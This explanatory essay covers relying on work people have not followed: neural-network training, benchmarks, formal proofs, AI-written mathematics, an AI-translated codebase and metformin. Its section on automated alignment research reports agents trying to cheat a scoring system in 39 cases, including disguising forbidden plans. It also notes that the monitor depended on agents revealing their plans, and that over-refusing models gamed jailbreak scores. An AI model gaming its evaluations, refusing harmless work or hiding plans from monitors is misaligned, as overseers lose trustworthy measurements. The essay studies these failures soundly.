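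All of these experiments with wheels and sliders also gave people a fixed set of settings. Inventors often put old tools to new uses or combine parts from different trades, and Saral and colleagues accept that this may take more reasoning than adjusting an existing tool. Robert Boyd, one of Derex's co-authors, points to a 2015 experiment in which people built virtual totem poles and had to make tools to make other tools. The harder the task, the more people gained from seeing what others had done. But copying may not be enough if people know nothing about the parts. In a game described by Rambler's *Найден один из главных секретов человеческой изобретательности*, players who combined meaningless symbols instead of familiar objects did no better than chance, even when they could watch one another.

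## Improving a neural network without knowing how it works

Trial and selection is better suited to improving neural networks than bows or manioc processing, because trials are easy to run and networks can be copied exactly. But like manioc cooks, engineers may judge results by a measure that misses the harm that matters.

### One training step

To train a network to continue English text, engineers start with random weights, the network's adjustable numbers. The training program might feed in "The cat sat on the", and the network computes a probability for every word that could come next. If it gives "mat", the true next word, 20 per cent, the error by a common measure is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. The error would be 0 if "mat" had got 100 per cent.

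The program then calculates a slope for every weight, which is how fast the error would rise if that weight went up slightly. It moves each weight a little way against its slope:

new weight = old weight − *η* × slope,

where *η*, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If the network had only two weights, with slopes of 0.5 and −2, and *η* were 0.01, the first weight would go down by 0.005 and the second up by 0.02. Together these changes would lower the error by about 0.01 × (0.5² + 2²) = 0.0425. The probability of "mat" would rise to nearly 21 per cent. The program then repeats the step with other text, many times over.

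Students in the wheel experiment had to roll a wheel to find out whether a change helped. The training program can calculate the slopes for all the weights at once, even if there are billions, so it doesn't have to try each weight in turn. This makes training far more efficient than blind guessing. But a slope only gives the direction in which to move a weight, and the program can use it without anyone knowing what the weight does.

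The rest of the work is more like making bows. Engineers choose a design, some data and a learning rate, train a network and test it on benchmarks, standard sets of problems with an agreed way of scoring the answers. They keep the choices that score better, and other engineers copy those choices. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, on the website of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes competition for the top of benchmark rankings as the main way machine learning advances.

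### What a scaling law predicts

Engineers can't afford to train a very large network many times, so they try to predict its error from smaller ones. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, explain that within one family of designs, the average error on new text falls along a smooth curve as engineers add computing power, data or weights. Such a curve is called a scaling law. For computing power *C*, a simple version is

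*E* = *k*/*C*ᵇ,

where *E* is the average error and engineers estimate *k* and *b* from small networks. If *b* were 0.05, ten times the computing power would cut the error by 11 per cent, and a hundred times would cut it by 21 per cent.

Engineers can't tell from the average error what a network has learned to do. Suppose one word in every hundred is the answer to a sum, and the error averages 2.00 both on those words and on the rest. If the network learns to do the sums perfectly and nothing else, the overall average falls to 1.98. It could also fall to 1.98 if the network got slightly better at every word but still couldn't add. Engineers who had correctly predicted 1.98 would still have to test the network to find out which had happened.

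Nobody knows why the error follows such a curve. Some researchers think the structure of the data causes it, and others think the network's design and training method also matter. According to Simon and colleagues, no theory can yet reliably predict *b* for realistic networks.

### The dispute over alchemy

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht received an award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for an older paper. In his speech, Rahimi said that the field had become alchemy. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) explains that he meant the field relied on more and more tricks that worked in practice but that people understood very poorly.

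Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, found this criticism insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that engineering has nearly always come before theory. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He also thought the criticism was dangerous. Researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because they couldn't prove training would succeed, even though it often did.

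Rahimi and Recht (2017) soon clarified, in *An Addendum to Alchemy*, that they wanted better experiments more than better theory, and that they did not want anyone to invent less. They pointed out that engineers adjust their designs until the usual training methods work on them. A faster training method may then produce a network that does worse on new examples, which is the same problem the bow maker has with limbs and string.

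One of their own examples shows the value of finding a cause. A change to the way a computer rounded numbers had upset the training of a network. A colleague found that the change had rounded a setting from 0.999 to 1, which made the program divide by zero. Knowing this made it possible to fix the bug at once, whereas trial and error might have led someone to redesign the network to avoid it. According to *Google AI Expert*, Rahimi and others later suggested removing the parts of a new method one at a time to see which mattered.

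LeCun's examples show that people can build something useful before they understand it. Controlled experiments may still help them build, and LeCun himself called understanding a good thing. The two sides disagreed more about how to describe the field than about what it should do next.

Researchers have since explained some of what puzzled them. One result concerns the learning rate. Near the bottom of a valley in the error, the error is roughly ½*sw*², where *w* is a weight's distance from its best value and *s* measures how sharply the valley curves. The slope is *sw*, so one training step changes the distance from *w* to

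(1 − *ηs*)*w*.

The weight gets closer to its best value only if the curvature *s* is less than 2/*η*, where *η* is the learning rate. If *η* is 0.1, the limit is 20. At a curvature of 25, each step multiplies the distance by −1.5, so the weight overshoots its best value and lands further away on the other side. In experiments on whole networks, the curvature typically climbs to about 2/*η* and then stays near it. Simon and colleagues report that researchers can now largely explain why it stops there, but not why it climbs in realistic networks.

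Theory has also helped engineers carry settings over from small networks to large ones. Yet more than eight years after the speech, Simon and colleagues write that engineers still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in their daily work. They expect a theory of average behaviour, similar to the physics of gases. Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"* expresses doubt that anyone will ever fully explain a single network, because people grow networks more than they design them. Both could be right, since a physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking individual molecules.

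### Whether it helps to know where a fact is stored

Engineers can inspect every weight in a network, so they might hope to repair it by finding the part responsible for a fault and changing only that part. In 2022, researchers tried this with facts such as the city where a famous building stands. They disrupted a network's processing of the building's name, then restored the original activations (the numbers the network computes while processing one input) one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brought back the right answer, they inferred that the layer stored the fact. They then rewrote facts by changing the weights in such layers.

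Peter Hase and colleagues tested this reasoning in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). If the edits succeeded because the tracing had found the fact, they should work best in the layers where the tracing placed it. Hase and colleagues found almost no such relationship. Edits could work well in other layers, and the tracing results were little help in choosing a layer. The tracing may still have been right about where the network stored the fact, because changing a fact doesn't necessarily require editing the layer that stores it.

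Other researchers look for a concept vector, a direction in the space of activations that represents one concept. They can then steer the network by pushing its activations along that direction while it runs. Steering alone has a mixed record. In a 2025 comparison called AxBench, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues found that written instructions worked best for getting language models to express a chosen concept, followed by fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. Steering may be more useful as part of training, and a large 2026 experiment gives some evidence of this.

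### An automated search for ten fixes

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked whether AI agents could find training methods that make language models behave better. They chose ten failures that benchmarks already measured and, for each failure, a model with 2 to 7 billion weights. Two of the three researchers did the work at Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 4.8 powered the agents.

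| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up the truth to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage |
| Deception | States under pressure what it otherwise treats as false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given does not support |
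| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flaw in the measure of success |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a method and write a short paper explaining it before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could read one another's code and scores, but they couldn't see the test questions or use a stronger model's answers as training data.

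Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap to a perfect score that it closed. A model that rises from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 0.75 of its gap. They used three to five benchmarks per failure and took the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* shares. Shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4, so a method had to do well on every benchmark to score well.

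The best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never worked on. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Anthropic's summary goes further than the evidence when it adds that the fixes did not degrade the models' other abilities. The models' ability to follow detailed instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each fall on its own could have been due to chance, but falls in all ten would be surprising if nothing had changed. The test could reliably detect only falls of more than about 11 to 13 points.

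Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers to propose methods. All had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the six human proposals closed 20 per cent of the gap on average, while the agents' best method closed 82 per cent in the main run.

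But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure. The best of 150 scores also tends to overstate how good its method is. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest would be about 5 points too high. On the four failures where a human idea earned any credit, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average to overtake the best human idea. So the comparison shows that many tested attempts beat a single untested one, but not that the agents started with better ideas. The agents did no better when Chen and colleagues gave them a human idea to start from.

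A weaker model can improve a stronger one in the same way. Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of the usual alignment training. After 60 hours, the best set had closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released version. However, Sonnet had been working to raise the score on the same kind of test that Chen and colleagues used for the comparison.

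### Whether anyone could say why the fixes worked

In their papers, the agents gave reasons for their methods in advance. The best method for deception used pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement planted in them was true. The agent reasoned that a model trained only to correct falsehoods might learn to contradict everything, whereas the pairs would force it to respond to whether the statement was true. The agent also left unchanged the layers where earlier research had located factual knowledge, to avoid damaging that knowledge. Both reasons are sensible, but a high score for the whole method doesn't show that either is correct.

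One of the human proposals cites better evidence about what goes wrong inside the model. In 2025 Irpan and colleagues worked with the same model, Gemma-2-2B, which resisted pressure from users 49 per cent of the time. This rose to 86 per cent when they copied in activations from a version of the prompt without the pressure, but only to about 62 per cent when they trained the model to give its unpressured answers under pressure. Copying activations requires an unpressured version of every prompt, so it is more useful as a diagnosis than as a fix. The result suggests that pressure kept the model from giving a right answer it still had, in which case teaching it more facts would not help.

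To find out which parts of a method mattered, Chen and colleagues repeated the search for sycophancy with some techniques forbidden.

| What the agents could use | Most of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning, public data only | 6.0% |
| Plain fine-tuning, any permitted data | 4.5% |
| Fine-tuning plus self-distillation | 18.7% |
| Any permitted technique | 26.4% |

Plain fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce chosen answers word by word. Self-distillation trains it to match all the probabilities computed by a frozen copy of itself. For example, the model can be trained to answer a pressured question the way the copy answers a plain one. Self-distillation made the largest difference. When Chen and colleagues lifted the restrictions, 74 per cent of the agents' methods also used steering. The winning method steered the copy away from sycophancy and then trained the model to match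 it.

Knowing something about the model's internals may therefore have helped with the last 7.7 points. The evidence is thin, because the unrestricted agents could also use other techniques forbidden in the third search. Each search also ran only once, on one model, and Chen and colleagues did not check these results on a benchmark the agents had not worked on. Even if steering did help, the experiment does not show what it changed in the trained model.

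It is also unclear why the winning method reduced deception no more than a method from the middle of the agents' ranking. Chen and colleagues used Petri, a program in which one AI model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour and a judge rates the worst of it from 1 to 10. The original model scored 7.5 for deception. The mid-ranked method lowered this to 5.4, and the winning method lowered it to 5.7. There may have been nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, the model may have been near its limit, or the gains may have been too small to detect. Chen and colleagues have not run the experiments that would distinguish these explanations.

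### When the score is wrong

Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. It doesn't require an intention to cheat, since selection favours whatever raises the score. For example, a jailbreak benchmark counts harmful answers, so a model that refuses every request gets full marks even though it is useless.

Chen and colleagues saw this happen when they gave three teams of agents one jailbreak benchmark each and set a separate limit on how often a model could refuse harmless requests. On two of the benchmarks, methods that exceeded this limit closed 80 and 95 per cent of the gap, compared with 29 and 43 per cent for methods that stayed within it. One method produced a model that complied with only 6 per cent of harmless requests. Even the winning methods that stayed within the limit made almost no difference, on average, on benchmarks their team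 had not used. A team that worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark closed 71 per cent of the gap there and 2 per cent on a second benchmark, but made the model worse on a third, where the figure was −12 per cent.

A monitoring program also found agents trying to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, an agent imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as results came from these attempts. But the monitor relied partly on agents revealing their plans in their written reasoning, which future models may not do.

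A score can also be wrong because the people who wrote the test made mistakes. SWE-bench Verified, which developers widely used to compare models, contains 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. A model passes a problem if its code passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent of the problems they reviewed.

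In one problem, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description. A programmer could solve the problem correctly and still fail by choosing another name. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

The auditors chose problems that a model often failed, so the share of flawed problems is probably lower in the whole benchmark than in their sample. But the 82 flawed problems they found are 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500, so a model that solved only the others would score about 84 per cent. The best models had already reached 80.9. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one case its reasoning included details from the software's release notes, presumably from its training data. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original problems or solutions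 from memory. Developers who kept selecting models by this score would increasingly have been selecting those that had memorised the answers.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that as well. Its report, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. The reviewing engineers judged 249 of 731 tasks to be broken, leaving 482 sound ones. The best model had passed 80.3 per cent, or about 587, so it must have passed at least 105 tasks that the engineers considered broken. Some of these had tests too weak to catch an incomplete solution.

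Benchmarks with these flaws can still be useful. Koyejo argues in *Compass and certificate* that a benchmark can guide progress without certifying that a system is ready for use. When models solved few of the SWE-bench problems, a higher score probably meant better programming, despite the flawed tests. As scores rose, the flaws accounted for a larger share of the remaining failures. The engineers who found the flaws had to understand the programming problems, but not the networks being tested.

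Much AI safety research has no benchmark. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that when a task is hard for people to judge, automated research on it may look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Developers would then be wrongly confident that they had made a model safe.

Tests can also miss failures in models that developers have examined closely. When Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, it could not find a single root cause. It found that biased reasoning was less common in its newer models and suspected that changes in training were responsible, but it had only some evidence for this. Its pre-release tests had not revealed such severe misbehaviour. It has since added tests for these behaviours, which may catch them next time but won't necessarily catch new kinds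 of failure.

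## Building on proofs, programs and discoveries that nobody has followed

People build products on neural networks that others trained, without retracing the training. Long before neural networks existed, people relied on work they had not followed. Mathematicians cite theorems whose proofs they have never read, programmers call library functions that strangers wrote, and doctors prescribe drugs without knowing exactly how the drugs work.

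### What the user has to know

All of these people use a short statement in place of the work behind it. A carpenter can use Pythagoras's theorem to find the diagonal of a square floor with 5-metre sides, by adding 25 and 25 and taking the square root, which gives 7.07 metres. The carpenter doesn't need to know any proof of the theorem, but does need to know what it is about and that it holds only for flat triangles with a right angle. If a corner of the floor is 80 degrees, the diagonal opposite it is 6.43 metres, and a 7.07-metre beam will be 64 centimetres too long.

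The carpenter therefore has to understand what the theorem means and the conditions under which it holds, but not its proof. Similarly, a programmer has to know which inputs a function accepts and what it returns, but not how it works. A doctor has to know which patients a drug helps, at what dose, and who should not take it.

Users also need a reason to believe the statement. The owner of the table of square roots could check an entry by squaring it, but few theorems can be tested so easily. Users usually rely on people who have checked the proof and, since the 1970s, sometimes on a computer.

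### The four-colour theorem

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof that four colours are enough for any flat map, if regions that share a border must differ in colour. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of these. They showed that it must contain at least one of nearly 1,500 arrangements of neighbouring regions. They then used a computer to show, for every arrangement, that a four-colouring of some smaller map could be turned into a four-colouring of the original. Every smaller map can be coloured with four colours, so the smallest map that needs five could be too, which is a contradiction. Therefore no map needs five colours. The computer ran for more than a thousand hours, and nobody could repeat its work by hand.

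In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was not a proof in the traditional sense, because no mathematician could survey it from beginning to end. He considered part of the evidence to be, in effect, an experiment with a machine. He imagined mathematicians on Mars who accept results because a genius called Simon says he has verified them. He thought that appealing to a computer has the same form as appealing to Simon, though people have better grounds for trusting the computer.

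Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people survey a proof to find out whether it is a proof, and that being surveyable is not part of what makes it one. On this view, the computer gave mathematicians a new way of checking proofs but did not change what a proof is. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that mathematicians had always relied on calculations, which meant assuming that whoever did them made no mistake. Both replies are persuasive. Human checking was also not obviously safer than checking by computer. In 1981 a student, Ulrich Schmidt, found a significant error in the part of the proof that people had checked by hand. Appel and Haken later repaired the error.

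Still, few people had examined the programs. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to check the proof, gave up and produced a simpler one with 633 arrangements, which also needed a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner completed a formal proof in which a small program could check every step.

### The Kepler conjecture

Johannes Kepler suggested in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramids grocers make with oranges, which fill about 74 per cent of it. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with help from his student Samuel Ferguson. It had about 300 pages of text and relied on a computer to solve roughly 100,000 optimisation problems. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees, who reported after four years that they were 99 per cent certain of the proof but could not check all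 of the computer's work. The journal published it in 2005.

Hales was not satisfied with 99 per cent certainty, so he started a project to write a formal proof. He expected it to take about 20 years, and finished in 2014 with 21 collaborators. A sceptic no longer has to trust the referees or follow the original 300-page proof, but still has to read the final statement and the definitions it uses.

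### How a proof assistant checks a proof

Proof assistants are programs that check formal proofs. Mathematicians and AI companies now mostly use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013. A person first writes the definitions and the statement to be proved in Lean's language. A person or an AI system then writes the proof, often as brief commands such as "simplify". Lean expands these commands into a full derivation, in which every step applies a basic rule or a theorem that Lean has already checked. A small program called the kernel then checks each step against the rules and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow them.

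For example, one rule allows a proof to go from "if A, then B" and "A" to "B". Suppose a proof contains the lines "if a number ends in 0, then 5 divides it" and "70 ends in 0", and concludes that 5 divides 70. The kernel puts 70 in place of "a number" in the first line, then confirms that the second line matches the part after "if" and the conclusion matches the part after "then". It doesn't need any information about division.

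The source of the proof therefore doesn't matter, because the kernel will reject a bad derivation whether it came from a faulty command or an unreliable AI system. Users have to trust the kernel instead, but it is short enough for experts to read, and users can compare it with independently written kernels. They also have to check what the proof assumes, since Lean lets authors leave a gap with the word "sorry". Lean can list every assumption behind a theorem, including these gaps.

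The kernel can't check whether the definitions and the statement express what their author meant. Some of Lean's conventions can mislead a newcomer. For instance, dividing any number by zero gives zero in its standard mathematical library.

### A flawless proof of the wrong statement

Suppose a programmer wants a function that finds square roots in whole numbers, rounding down, so that the root of 50 is 7. The programmer writes this definition:

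*r* is a root of *x* if *r* × *r* ≤ *x*.

The programmer then asks an AI system for a formal proof that every whole number from 0 upwards has a root. The system answers with *r* = 0. Since 0 × 0 = 0, which is no greater than any of these numbers, 0 is a root of each. Every step is valid, and the kernel accepts the proof.

The programmer forgot to say that the root must be the largest number that fits. The definition should have been:

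*r* is a root of *x* if *r* × *r* ≤ *x* < (*r* + 1) × (*r* + 1).

Under this definition, 7 is a root of 50, because 49 ≤ 50 < 64, and 0 is not, because 50 is not less than 1. Under the faulty definition, every number from 0 to 7 is a root of 50. Someone who used the roots from the proof would calculate a diagonal of 0 metres for the carpenter's floor.

The programmer could have caught the mistake without reading the proof. They could have tried the definition on a case with a known answer, such as whether 3 is a root of 50, or asked for a proof that every number has only one root, which is impossible under the faulty definition. Both checks require understanding square roots. In research mathematics, where a definition may depend on hundreds of others, few people may be able to make such checks.

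### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, covering 372 families of related results, from a model it had not released. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. These results reportedly include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of fast computation, and an answer to a question about operator algebras open since the 1940s. An independent advisory group of mathematicians, which OpenAI consulted about the release, has not endorsed the findings.

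About 42 per cent of OpenAI's main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports a company representative's estimate that about half the results were published without full verification. The two figures may measure different things. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors.

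OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a wrong sign invalidated a central argument in one of them, and therefore a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Fakti.bg reports OpenAI's claim that it found the error in an internal audit, while the first Infobae article credits outside experts.

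The three withdrawals show how an error spreads when people, or machines, build on statements they have not checked. Suppose 2 per cent of a set of results are wrong and a new paper relies on ten of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten is wrong is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. Formal proofs greatly reduce this risk, provided someone has also checked the definitions and the new paper uses each result exactly as formally stated.

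Mathematicians have so far examined only a small part of the release. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would help outsiders judge how often the model succeeds.

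Even a complete formal proof doesn't show where its ideas came from. In August OpenAI had published a smaller set of results, described in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with a Lean proof for each. Lean's kernel had confirmed that the arguments were valid, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. A reader who knows that an argument extends a familiar paper can start from that paper and may understand the new argument much faster.

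### Citing a theorem and reusing its method

The geometer William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians' real product is human understanding of mathematics. He thought the dispute over the four-colour theorem reflected people's desire to understand why it was true, and had little to do with doubts about its truth.

As a young man, Thurston proved one theorem after another about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. Outsiders found his papers hard to learn from, and within a few years most people had left the subject, partly because they expected him to finish it. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more time explaining his ideas and teaching people how to use them. He published fewer theorems, but many others joined in and proved their own. These are his own recollections, and the two subjects differed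 in other ways, but they suggest that a field can gain theorems while losing the people who could continue it.

The opposite view is that a verified statement is enough, and for some purposes it clearly is. For example, it is hard to divide a network's members into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A fast method from 1995 guarantees at least 87.8 per cent of the maximum number of links. In 2004 Subhash Khot and colleagues showed that no fast method can guarantee more if the Unique Games Conjecture and a standard assumption about which problems are hard are both true. If OpenAI's proof of the conjecture is correct, researchers can stop looking for a better fast method, even if none of them can follow the proof.

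People need more than a theorem's statement to reuse its method of proof on another problem. Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes, which are whole numbers above 1 divisible only by 1 and themselves. His proof multiplies together the primes in any finite list and adds 1. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so its prime factors are missing from the list.

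Now suppose someone wants to show that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, as 3, 7 and 11 do. Citing Euclid's theorem doesn't help, because nearly all of his infinitely many primes might leave a remainder of 1. But his method works after a small change:

1. Take any finite list of such primes, multiply them together, multiply by 4 and subtract 1. The list 3 and 7 gives 4 × 21 − 1 = 83.
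2. The result is odd and leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4.
3. Numbers that leave a remainder of 1 always have a product that leaves 1. The result must therefore have at least one prime factor that leaves 3.
4. No prime on the list divides the result, so this factor is new.

Someone who understands this argument can also predict where it fails, which someone who knows only the statement cannot do. The argument doesn't work for primes that leave a remainder of 1, because a number that leaves 1 may have only prime factors that leave 3. For example, 21 leaves 1, but its prime factors, 3 and 7, both leave 3.

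Some of OpenAI's manuscripts may be useful only for citation. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI rubbish, though Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at cited other authors better. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports a wider doubt about whether others can build on the reasoning.

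This may change. A formal proof contains every step, so people can study it for as long as they like, perhaps with an AI system to explain it. OpenAI has also promised to pay for workshops on the results. But Appel and Haken proved the four-colour theorem fifty years ago, and nobody has found a short proof since. Thurston was right that mathematics needs people who understand methods, because they are the ones who can adapt them. But a verified statement is also progress, even before anyone understands its proof.

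### Translating half a million lines of Bun

Programmers have always built on code they have not read, but they could usually assume that somebody had read it. That assumption failed for much of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of an unreleased Anthropic AI model translated Bun into Rust, another programming language, in 11 days. Sumner created Bun, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025, so he has an interest in the result.

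The old version was in Zig, a language in which programmers have to write instructions for releasing memory that the program no longer needs. If they forget one, the program slowly fills the computer's memory, and if they release the same memory twice, it may crash. Bun had many such bugs. Rust releases memory automatically and rejects most code that would use it after release.

In May 2026 up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once on translating 535,496 lines of Zig. Sumner spent about three hours agreeing with Claude on rules for the translation, and tested them on three files before starting on all 1,448. He then watched the output, and when something went wrong he usually changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. He puts the cost at about $165,000, and estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

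The finished change added more than a million lines. Sumner compared many of them with the Zig originals, but he relied mainly on Bun's tests, which are written in TypeScript. Bun runs TypeScript, so the same tests worked on both versions unchanged. On Linux there were about 60,000 tests containing 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on all platforms, and he reports that nobody had skipped or deleted any.

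A set of tests is like the statement of a theorem in that programmers can rely on what it covers without reading the code. But unlike a theorem, which covers every case that meets its conditions, tests cover only the cases someone thought to write down. The translation passed every test, yet by July users and developers had found 19 faults that it had introduced.

Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one place, Bun's programmers had put a necessary instruction inside an assertion, a line that checks whether something is true. Zig carries out the instruction in every version of the program. The Rust translation used a kind of assertion that is left out of the version users receive, so the instruction was left out too. Some web pages then failed to update while their developers were working on them, although the Bun programmers' own test version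 worked.

Another fault came from a temporary number that the model had put in and never replaced. It limited Bun to storing 270,272 long file names, down from 8.4 million, which was too few for some real projects. In a third case, Bun had always ignored a stray byte at the end of certain texts, but the new version crashed on it. Perhaps nobody had ever promised that Bun would ignore the byte, but with enough users, somebody will come to depend on almost anything a program does. Programmers call this Hyrum's law, after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright.

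### What maintaining the new Bun has shown

The translation fixed many of the old faults. Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that are gone from the Rust version. In one test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes. Prisma, a company that runs its customers' programs on Bun, found in its own tests that a memory leak and a database fault had disappeared. The programmer Willison (2026) independently confirmed that Anthropic was already distributing the Rust version inside Claude Code, its programming tool.

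The team released the Rust version to everyone on 20 August, along with many new features (*Bun 1.4*, 2026). *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) followed on 4 September with fixes for 202 issues, 15 of which it labels as new in the August version. One of these made downloads with a time limit of four seconds or less stop too early.

It is hard to tell how many of these faults the translation caused. The August version also had new features, and the release notes don't distinguish the faults they caused from those the translation caused. One fault involved arrays that contain themselves, which are probably handled by Bun's JavaScript engine, a separate program that nobody translated. Many of the other faults may be older than the translation.

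The September version also added major features, so the team can evidently still change the program. Sumner says the new code feels very similar to the old, and anyone who understood the old code can understand the new. Naur's view of programs would lead us to expect this, since the translation kept the old structure and the people who knew the reasons for it stayed. A harder test would be whether programmers who never knew the Zig version could also understand and change the program.

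Rust's protection against memory faults is also conditional. The compiler can't guarantee that memory is handled correctly in sections marked "unsafe", which make up about 4 per cent of the new code. Sections are often marked this way because they call libraries in other languages. Someone who knew only that Bun is now written in Rust might assume that such faults were impossible.

### Metformin

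Tests of a drug cover even less than tests of a program, because nobody can try a drug on every kind of patient. Doctors still prescribe many drugs without fully understanding how they work. Carter's *The Legibility Problem* (2026) gives the example of metformin, which millions of people with diabetes have taken over about 70 years. Researchers know that it makes the liver release less sugar, but they still disagree about how it does this and how much of its effect begins in the gut.

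Doctors can rely on metformin because trials have measured its effects. The UK Prospective Diabetes Study reported in 1998 that overweight patients assigned to metformin were about a third less likely to die over roughly ten years than those treated mainly by diet. Doctors also know the main conditions for using it safely. The kidneys remove metformin from the blood, so in people with severe kidney disease it can build up and contribute to a dangerous excess of acid. Doctors therefore need to know how the drug leaves the body, but they can prescribe it without knowing how it lowers blood sugar.

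The trials give much less guidance about new uses. Diabetics on metformin seemed to get less cancer than other diabetics, and researchers suggested several mechanisms that might explain this. But in a trial of more than 3,600 people with breast cancer but not diabetes, reported in 2022, the drug did not help keep the cancer from returning. Researchers needed a new trial because they did not fully understand how metformin works. If they had, they might have predicted the result or chosen patients who were more likely to benefit.

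### When people can't understand the statement

The statement about metformin uses familiar ideas, such as blood sugar, dose and kidney function. Carter, a computational biologist, worries about discoveries that people don't have the concepts to understand, which he calls the legibility problem. AI systems might describe what they find in concepts that don't match any human ones, and communicate it in ways that suit other AI systems better than people. He distinguishes this from the problem of seeing what happens inside a neural network, because engineers might be able to inspect every part of a system and still not understand its discoveries.

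His main comparison is with chess. Grandmasters study the moves that computer programs recommend and play better than any earlier generation, although they cannot make sense of some moves the best programs make. Players can trust such moves because the programs win. Carter points out that chess has fixed rules, but a scientific discovery may change the concepts people use to describe the world, as the theory of evolution did. Human scientists took generations to adopt some of these changes, and he thinks AI systems could make new ones within months.

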